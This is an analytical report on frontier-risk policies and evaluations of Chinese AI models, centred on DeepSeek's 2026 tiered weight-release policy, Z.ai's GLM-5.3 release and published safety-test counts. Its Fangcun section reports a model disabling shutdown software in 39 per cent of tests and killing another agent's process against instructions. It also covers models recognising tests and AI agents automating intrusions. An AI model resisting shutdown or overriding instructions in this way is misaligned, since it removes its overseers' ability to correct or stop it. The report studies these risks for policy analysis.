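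CAISI's next evaluation, published by NIST on 1 May as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), tested the new model's abilities on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put V4 Pro close to models only two months old. On 285 difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32 per cent from a sample of the tasks, while Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. CAISI reported no jailbreak or hijacking results this time.

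Measurements of hacking ability are more useful than refusal rates for applying a capability threshold, but DeepSeek had published no threshold to compare with the 32 per cent. The lag is only partly reassuring, because if a hosted American model reaches a dangerous level and DeepSeek matches it eight months later, anybody will be able to download DeepSeek's model and the company will not be able to take it back.

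### V4.1 Flash and the Fangcun tests

DeepSeek published the report on its next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that September. The report describes filtering the pre-training data, the text and images from which a model first learns, for quality, relevance and duplication, but it does not describe a filter for dangerous material. In its general statement, DeepSeek says it screens out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, which are mostly content security concerns.

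Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that stay with a model after someone downloads it. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that by November 2026 some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyber offence from training was a good but imperfect method.

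Fangcun had just run 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026, to see whether an agent built on the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. Reuters reported the results in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and worked through the company's public interface between 4 and 25 October. Any runs before the release were presumably on older versions, which Fangcun used for comparison.

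In the best-known result, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun also told it explicitly to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. An operator who knows to give this instruction can therefore prevent most of this behaviour. In another test, which involved a long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

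The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones on blackmail, access to dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut the model down. Li told the state-owned Global Times that the work did not mean Fangcun had found problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to draw attention to problems the industry shares. The newspaper reported that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Neither article gives a shutdown figure for another company's model, so it is unclear whether 39 per cent is unusually high.

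Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Results from an unrelated benchmark support this. *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of AI models in conversation and when they control robots, checked V4.1 Flash's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected a test. It found them in 255 of 660 episodes with hazardous tasks, or 39 per cent (the match with Fangcun's shutdown figure is a coincidence). The rate ranged from 9 to 61 per cent across six groups of episodes. Such signs also appeared in 31 per cent of episodes with harmless tasks, so danger is not the only trigger.

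This could bias the results in either direction. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would disable the shutdown software more often in real use than it did for Fangcun. But a model might also treat an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle and do things it would not do otherwise.

Several Western frameworks cover loss of control. A company with a threshold for it would have had to say whether a result like Fangcun's was acceptable. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment.

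### Attackers using DeepSeek

Hackers were already using DeepSeek's models. In August 2026 the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek the AI of choice for Chinese hackers because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm could not always identify which model the hackers were using, and it also found a group using Anthropic's Claude Code.

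The American security company CrowdStrike described a larger case at the end of October. A group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over eleven days from 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets several AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion together. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got inside nine organisations and installed a backdoor.

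This is strong evidence that attackers find DeepSeek useful, but weaker evidence that it gave them new abilities. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX can also work with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A human operator directed the intrusions in Mandarin, and the techniques were familiar. The agents mainly added speed and scale, and a cyber threshold would need to specify how much of an increase in either is unacceptable.

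The news reports also do not identify the DeepSeek model the group used, so it may be a coincidence that the attacks began on the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017. Nor do they specify whether the group used DeepSeek's hosted service or a downloaded copy of the weights. DeepSeek could have closed an account on its service, but it could have prevented misuse of a downloaded copy only before it published the weights. About five weeks after CrowdStrike's findings, DeepSeek issued a policy on when it would publish model weights.

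## DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek added a twelve-page document to the transparency centre on its website, titled *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*, or "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". It explains how the company will decide whether to launch a new model and whether to let people download its weights, and sets out for the first time the conditions under which DeepSeek would withhold a model's weights. DeepSeek did not withdraw any model or give up on open weights, which it credits with speeding up research, letting outsiders check how a model behaves, and allowing users to keep their data on their own machines.

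### Four risks and how DeepSeek assesses them

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek worries that AI makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier for malicious people, for example by helping them design a weapon. It also worries that AI can manipulate the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people through persuasion and deception, and that people might lose the ability to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down.

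In DeepSeek's view, risk depends on a model's abilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where it runs. A model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is therefore a different case from one that does deceive them. DeepSeek plans to test what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. Fangcun's shutdown tests mostly measured tendency, since V4.1 Flash was plainly able to disable the software.

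DeepSeek then combines the test results with a risk model, an account of how a harm could come about, and judges how likely and how severe the harm is. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026) lists five things the company will record: severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. Presumably, marginal contribution means the danger a model adds to what people can already get, and cumulative contribution means the danger that builds up over many releases.

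### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with a set of existing open-weight models and a set of existing frontier models. It does this separately in each of the four risk areas, so a model's position in general rankings does not determine its tier.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
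| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight reference, but below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without service-level safeguards, and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red-line analysis compares a model's residual risk, the risk left after all the mitigations, with the level that DeepSeek says a released model must not reach. The safety margin is the distance between the two. According to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, DeepSeek must not publish the weights at L3 unless it has shown such a margin and recorded it internally. If DeepSeek judges a model's residual risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can pause the release, choose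 a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

An AI science and technology ethics committee supervises all of this and must approve any release of weights at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but its regular members all work for DeepSeek, whose models they assess.

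### Why approval for the API does not cover the weights

DeepSeek cannot filter or monitor downloaded copies of a model. For this reason, Exame explains, permission to offer a model through the website or API does not authorise publishing its weights. DeepSeek assesses the two kinds of release separately, so it could sell access to a model while keeping its weights private.

Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, points out that DeepSeek could withhold a model's weights and still launch the model commercially. That makes the promise easier to keep. But DeepSeek would lose some customers, because companies that run its models on their own servers to protect confidential data could switch to another developer's open weights.

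DeepSeek also turns off its service-level safeguards when it tests a model whose weights it plans to release. Its own jailbreak tests of R1, with and without the filter, show why this is necessary, since testing only the hosted chatbot would have measured a protection that downloaders don't get. Liu reports that this rule applies to every model DeepSeek intends to open, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the same. Cheng and IT之家 mention the test only as a condition of L2. If it is required only for L2, an L1 model could be released after an assessment with the filter on.

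Switching off the filter does not reproduce an attack in which someone fine-tunes the weights until the model stops refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece that predates the policy, report that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared with their safety training deliberately removed. OpenAI had prepared for this by fine-tuning gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks before deciding to release it. Neither Liu nor Cheng describes such a test in DeepSeek's procedure, although the company had acknowledged the danger in its *Nature* paper. Without one, DeepSeek could underestimate the danger of a model that is capable of harmful tasks but has been trained to refuse them.

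For open-weight releases at L2, DeepSeek promises to favour mitigations that keep working after download. The policy provides for safety training and for filtering the training data, which is the clearest example. The other measures for open weights are weaker: the company will publish a model card, cover the four risks in its licence and terms of use, follow public reports about its released models, and accept feedback. The MIT License, which DeepSeek has used so far, places no limits on what people do with a model, so the company would have to add terms or change the licence, though neither would stop a hacker who already ignores the law.

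### An invented model that leads only in cyber

The scores below are invented to show the procedure. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a greater ability to cause that kind of harm. DeepSeek would probably use several tests in each area.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight reference | Frontier reference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 78 | L2 |
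| Chemical and biological threats | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 51 | 57 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 33 | 41 | 60 | L1 |

The model's cyber score places it in L2 for cyberattacks, even though it is behind the best open models in the other three areas and would be behind them overall on an average of the four scores. DeepSeek cannot release the weights for some areas and not others, so the whole release has to meet the L2 conditions.

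Suppose the hosted model, with its filter, completes 3 out of 100 harmful hacking tasks, and the bare model completes 60. DeepSeek could approve the API based on the 3% result, but it has to judge the release of the weights by the 60% result. Its experts then do a red-line analysis. Say they have set the red line at a model that would let an unskilled person break into a well-defended company network. They find that the new model saves skilled hackers a lot of time but does not let beginners break in. The committee could then approve releasing the weights, perhaps to selected researchers first. If the model did let beginners break in, DeepSeek could offer it only as a service, remove some of its hacking ability, or delay the release.

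A cyber score of 80 would put the model in L3. DeepSeek would then have to show a margin below its red line. If it could not, the weights would stay private regardless of how the model did in the other areas.

DeepSeek already has a model with this kind of uneven profile. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a news item about the version released in August 2026, describes mixed benchmark results but impressive skill at detecting security vulnerabilities. According to OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가*, the model scored 83.3 on CyberGym, a test of hacking skills, compared with 83.1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, it scored 62.7 to Fable 5's 70.0. If CyberGym were the test and Fable 5 the frontier reference, V4-Pro-0813 would fall into L3 for cyberattacks.

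A different test could give a different tier. On CAISI's hacking challenges in the spring, V4 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5, which would put it well below the frontier. Some of the gap between the two results probably reflects real improvement, because DeepSeek's score on DeepSWE rose from 12.8 for the preview version to 62.7 in August. But DeepSeek chooses its own reference models, and a company that wants to publish has an incentive to choose tests that make its model look further behind. It could also do this unintentionally, by testing its own model hastily and comparing it with a rival's best published score.

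### Thresholds that move with rivals' releases

The boundary between DeepSeek's L1 and L2 tiers rises when another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, so some models that would have needed a red-line analysis before then no longer need one.

There is a serious case for this, because if a more dangerous model is already available to download, an attacker can use that one. DeepSeek would then achieve little by holding back a less dangerous model, and would deprive its honest users. Comparisons are also practical, since a company can run the same tests on two models, whereas nobody knows exactly how much hacking or biological skill would lead to a disaster. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, which it released after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues grant that this approach may seem sensible, but object that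 it rests on a "moving target", depends on a company's internal framework and involves no outside oversight.

The least careful open-weight developer in the world could set DeepSeek's threshold. Suppose, using invented scores, that a cyber score of 70 is enough for a small criminal group to shut down a hospital network. A rival with no safety framework publishes an open-weight model that scores 72. DeepSeek's next model scores 71, which puts it in L1, so the company can publish it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though it is above the dangerous level.

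Small steps cause a similar problem. If two companies take turns publishing open models with cyber scores of 55, 60, 65 and 70, each release after the first raises the score by only five points, but together they raise it by fifteen. DeepSeek has noticed this, since it promises to record each model's cumulative contribution, but no account of the policy suggests that a high cumulative figure would move a model into a higher tier.

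A second dangerous model can also add more risk than is claimed, because attackers care about price, ease of use and how often a model refuses, as well as capability. Chinese hackers could choose among many models, and according to TeamT5, they favoured DeepSeek partly for its weak guardrails. A cheap model that rarely refuses can therefore do more damage than the best model, even if it is slightly less capable.

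L3 has a similar problem. A company that stays eight months behind the best American models, as CAISI judged V4 Pro to be, will seldom reach the frontier reference in any area. The strictest rule will therefore seldom apply to it, even as its models become far more capable than today's frontier, and the red-line analysis at L2 is then the main protection. The boundary between L1 and L2 can stop rising for a while. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Alibaba and Tencent had recently released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. If all the leading open-weight developers did that, a DeepSeek model with full cyber abilities would stand out and land in L2.

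Relative tiers are a reasonable way to decide which models need extra scrutiny, but a poor reason to exempt other models from scrutiny. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open weights by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes release tiers that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use, so a rival's release would not by itself lower the bar. DeepSeek could keep its tiers and fix most of the problem by doing a red-line analysis of every major model, including those in L1.

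### Red lines and a margin that outsiders cannot see

The red lines are the only part of the policy that could set a fixed limit on danger. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on the emerging international discussion. Anthropic's thresholds also depend on judgement, through words such as "significantly", but Anthropic published them, so critics can argue that a level is too high or that a particular model has reached it. Cheng, Liu and TechNode all explain what DeepSeek's red lines are for, but none reports where DeepSeek draws them. A company that has not publicly committed to a particular line can move it when an important model comes close.

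A related difficulty is that DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin internally, so outsiders cannot check how large the margin was or whether the experts disagreed. The internal record still has some value, because someone has to write down an argument, the committee has to approve it, and a regulator or a new manager could later read it. Cheng lists how to quantify the margin among the questions the whole industry has yet to answer.

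DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that the company evaluated it under the policy. The card, together with any technical report, will name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of external evaluations, and give the reasons for the release decision. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, readers will learn why it thought a model was safe enough, even if they do not see the margin itself. Such disclosure would be a large change for the industry. Actualno reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies in recent years and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them.

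Before it released the policy, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro-0813 independently. Concordia AI published its systemic risk assessment on 25 November 2026, more than three months after DeepSeek launched the model and too late to influence the launch. The policy provides for summaries of external evaluations in the model card, but accounts of the policy do not mention any requirement to obtain an external evaluation before publishing weights, even at L3. Liu doubts that AI companies in general will strictly keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek would find such promises hardest to keep for a frontier model, because that is the model it would most want to publish.

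### The EU Code's list of risks

DeepSeek's choice of risks closely follows the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always assess.

| EU Code of Practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
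| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |

The explanations are similar too. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and Liu's account of DeepSeek's definition is almost identical. Both documents treat a model's tendencies, as well as its abilities, as a source of risk. DeepSeek's staff most likely consulted the Code directly, though they could have taken the same ideas from another document that drew on it. The similarity does not show that DeepSeek has signed the Code or complies with it.

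DeepSeek's policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has no separate category for AI that automates AI research, which Google DeepMind's framework covers. The Code treats self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model, and DeepSeek may do the same. The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, whereas DeepSeek's policy concentrates on its four risks.

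The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can cause widespread harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. DeepSeek uses the term more loosely. IT之家 reports that the company treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms, and that the policy concerns risks from models with high-impact dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses.

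The EU's definition is also partly relative, because a capability is "high-impact" if it matches or exceeds those of the most advanced models. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. A model above this fixed threshold stays covered even after rivals overtake it, unless its developer can show that it poses no systemic risk. DeepSeek has no equivalent threshold, so its models can drop to L1 simply because others have improved.

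European terminology also includes safety margins. One framework that METR (2025) analysed compares risk assessments with "systemic risk tiers" and applies margins that depend on how uncertain the results are. DeepSeek will record its uncertainty, but the reports on its policy do not explain whether greater uncertainty requires a wider margin.

### Whether the policy is a frontier safety framework

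The December 2026 policy counts as a frontier safety framework because DeepSeek published it in its own name, it addresses severe risks, and it sets thresholds with consequences. The L2 and L3 boundaries are levels of ability at which DeepSeek promises to act, although other companies' models determine where those levels lie. The consequences include more analysis, committee approval and, at L3, no publication of weights without a margin. The policy would count even without its red lines, because the tiers alone meet the rule.

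The policy has all five parts of a safety framework. The evaluations are strong, particularly the tests without service-level safeguards, which suit a company that publishes its weights. The thresholds are the weakest part. Governance is in between, as a named committee can approve or refuse the release of weights but has no regular outside members.

It is also mostly a release policy. DeepSeek describes it as covering a model's whole life cycle and promises to protect its models and infrastructure from theft and unauthorised access. But the tiers apply to published weights and the hosted service, and the measures Cheng and 凤凰网 report for an unacceptable risk all concern release. OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments also restrict the development of dangerous models. DeepSeek has made no comparable promise about models it builds and uses only inside the company. This matters most for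 loss of control, because a model can evade the people running it without being released.

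## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI: the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. None of the three is known to have done so, while DeepSeek, which did not sign, has published one. The three signatories are the closest thing to a test of whether an international promise changes what a Chinese developer publishes.

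### Who signed and when

Zhipu (Z.ai), a start-up whose investors include Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi, signed at the summit in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company that had signed when the UK government told the press that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed to hold back models that were too dangerous.

The UK government added MiniMax and 01.AI to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, though the two companies may have agreed to the commitments some time earlier. According to MLex, MiniMax makes multimodal models and role-playing chatbots and has funding from Alibaba and Tencent. 01.AI, founded by former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models.

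On the day of the update, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a tool that lets developers publish reports on their safety work. The supporters MLex named were all American. The absence of Chinese companies among them is less surprising than the missing frameworks, because the tool supports a G7 code of conduct and China is not in the G7.

### What they had published by the deadline, and afterwards

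By March 2025, a month after the deadline, ten of the sixteen original signatories had a policy on METR's list, though xAI's was only a draft. Magic was the only one of the four February newcomers with one. The other nine signatories fell short in different ways:

| Signatory | Country | Joined | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | None | None |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None | None |
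| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None | None |
| Mistral | France | May 2024 | None | None |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None | None |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | None | Published |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices | Same |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Framework for on-device AI | Same |

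Zhipu's failure was fairly common at the time. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, judged that most of the sixteen signatories had not kept the promise in full. Its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral among those that fell short, along with Meta and xAI, which had at least published something.

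Nvidia is the best comparison for MiniMax and 01.AI. All three joined the list of signatories on the same day, and none had a policy a month later. According to METR, Nvidia had published one by December 2025, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not. Joining late can explain why they missed the February 2025 deadline, but not why they still had not published a policy ten months later. Nvidia's policy is itself modest, since it has no capability thresholds.

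The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI comes almost entirely from METR, whose comparison of policies still covered the same twelve companies in mid-2026. The AI Safety Index does not grade either company. A document that one of them issued only in Chinese, or late in 2026, could have escaped notice. MiniMax and Zhipu are also listed companies, which describe risks in their stock-market filings, but a warning about misuse in those filings would not by itself be a frontier safety framework.

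### Z.ai's answers to the index

Outsiders know much more about Z.ai. It was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which xAI and Mistral also did not answer. Of the 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing before a release, and three about models used inside the company.

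The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with measures against threats from models it deploys internally. It also calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products. The internal measures deserve some weight because a model can cause harm before its release, and DeepSeek's later policy concentrates on release.

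Z.ai could include measures like these in a framework, but it would still have to specify which test result would trigger them. The institute found no published document that does so. Reviewers also failed the company on risk assessment and on governance, where the institute found neither a clear structure nor a whistleblowing channel.

Z.ai answered the questionnaire, but its overall grade still fell from D in the winter edition to D-, the same grade as Alibaba, which had neither replied nor signed the Seoul commitments. Replying and signing are both indicators in the index's information-sharing domain, yet the two companies received the same grade there. Reviewers choose their own weights, so Alibaba may have made up the difference on other indicators. The institute praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

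### The review before GLM-5.3's open release

In August 2026, Z.ai came closest to doing what a frontier safety framework would require. It launched GLM-5.3 through its own products and API on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

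The previous model had already given grounds for caution. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI (2026). CAISI put its hacking ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model with more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports how far the cyber scores moved:

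| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved out of 869, longer time limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than the older model at finding flaws, which the older model already did well. It was much better at exploiting them, though still well behind the best American models. Z.ai made these measurements itself, and several come from single runs.

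In the card, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai wanted the skill and got more of it than it planned. A capability threshold is useful in this situation because the developer decides before training what level of capability would be too high.

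Lü (吕, 2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that since releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had worked with more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua University, Tencent and the security firm Qi An Xin. Together they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Some could cause widespread crashes in Android, Windows, macOS and widely used messaging software. Z.ai began submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases and opened a public ledger to track them. Lü counts 1,097 as medium or high severity, whereas Axios describes over a thousand as critical or high.

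Lü calls this work red-teaming, but the teams were testing other people's code, not the model itself. The search for vulnerabilities gives some evidence of how dangerous the model could be, since a model that finds serious flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. It does not show how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's refusals.

The company's other measures applied to the hosted model. Inc. Russia describes layered screening that blocks higher-risk requests, and a trusted-access programme that reserves the most sensitive offensive abilities for verified users. Neither measure applies to downloaded copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai also offered free security audits to open-source projects.

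It is unclear whether the two weeks of hardening changed the weights. The CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores on the model card for the public weights are identical to those Z.ai announced at launch. Either Z.ai did not repeat the tests on the hardened version, or the hardening left the model's abilities unchanged and affected, at most, how often it refuses, which users can reverse by fine-tuning. The card lists time limits and sampling settings for a dozen benchmarks but gives no results from the safety review. At one point, the model card showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

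Only 53 of the findings were public at launch, and the rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the affected projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company published the weights before the end of August, so some maintainers had perhaps two months' warning and others only a couple of weeks before anyone with enough hardware could use the model to look for the same flaws.

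There is an argument for releasing it anyway. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails kept the leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. That same month Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A company that believes this will be reluctant to write down a level of hacking skill at which it would keep a model private. But DeepSeek also defends open weights, and it has written down conditions for withholding them.

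Z.ai announced how long the delay would last, and no account of the launch mentions a test result that would have extended it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Z.ai released GLM-5.3 because it passed its review or because the two weeks ran out. They also can't tell what would happen with GLM-5.4, because the measures covered only one model. Z.ai's next notable promise, in September, was an option for business customers under which it keeps none of their data. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) calls this one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider, but the option does not address severe risks.

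### What three signatories can show

As far as the public record shows, the Seoul commitments did not lead any of the three companies to produce a framework. They may have led Z.ai to disclose a little more, since it answered the index's questions and publicly explained its delay. But Z.ai might have done both without signing, because a company that is willing to sign an international pledge and wants customers abroad is also more likely to fill in a foreign questionnaire. The two companies that signed later show no sign of the same effect.

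The signatories also did not take stronger precautions than other Chinese companies. Ding and Anderson report that by November 2026, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. None of the three had signed at Seoul. Z.ai, which had signed, acted earlier, in August, but it published the weights of a model that it had trained to be better at cyber tasks. All these steps came more than a year after the Seoul deadline and soon after models had become much better at hacking, so the pledge probably did not cause them.

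By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories lacked a policy in December 2025, including all three Chinese companies. If chance alone had decided which eight, all three would have been among them roughly 5 per cent of the time. That suggests Chinese signatories were less likely to publish a policy. However, if a policy needs capability thresholds to count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia also lack one, and the probability rises to about 14 per cent, which is weak evidence of a national difference.

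Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, also had no framework in June 2026, so signing had made no visible difference by then. If signing had given each of the three signatories an 80 per cent chance of publishing, and they decided independently, the chance that none would publish would have been less than 1 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance each, it would have been about a third. The three cases are therefore strong evidence that the promise was not enough to make a Chinese developer publish, but it may still have made publication somewhat more likely.

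## Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and ByteDance: safeguards announced model by model

In October and November 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each launched a flagship model and announced that they had limited how useful it would be to hackers. None of the three had published a frontier safety framework, so their statements about particular models are the best public evidence of how they handle severe risks. Chinese developers had published very few such statements before then.

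### SemiAnalysis's count of published test results

In an October 2026 report, the American research firm SemiAnalysis measured how rarely Chinese AI developers publish safety results for their models. It reviewed 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, 741 of the models were for products and 116 for research. SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were public, then looked for safety results in model cards, launch notes and technical reports.

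A model counted only if its developer had published a specific result for it, either a number or a substantive conclusion, on harmful output, toxicity, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim to have trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count, and a result for one model did not count for its other sizes and versions.

| What the developer had published | Models | Share |
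|---|---|---|
| A specific result, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A specific result, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety information, but no specific result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety information that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The first and last rows are SemiAnalysis's own figures. The middle two are calculated by subtraction, using the firm's total of 31 models with a specific result (3.6 per cent). The 13 models in the third row presumably came with statements too general to count. DeepSeek's evaluation of R1, published in *Nature* eight months after the model's release, is the kind of disclosure that belongs in the second row.

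The method produces a low share for any company that releases many sizes of the same model. If a developer publishes eight sizes and tests only the largest, SemiAnalysis counts one result out of eight, however thorough the test. Companies also name versions and sizes differently, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies' safety by their shares. The period starts in 2021, two years before any company had a frontier safety framework, which probably lowers the share further.

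A toxicity score counts the same as a test of hacking ability, so the 3.6 per cent figure overstates the share of models with published dangerous-capability results unless all 31 models included such a test. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more relevant to frontier safety frameworks than the 3.6 per cent figure, and the number of small models does not affect it.

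The firm measured disclosure, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. For example, most of CAICT's 2025 results for Qwen models would not count because they were anonymous. The Indian Express points out that the report gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some major launches, but American companies also release small models, and nobody has counted those in the same way.

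### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

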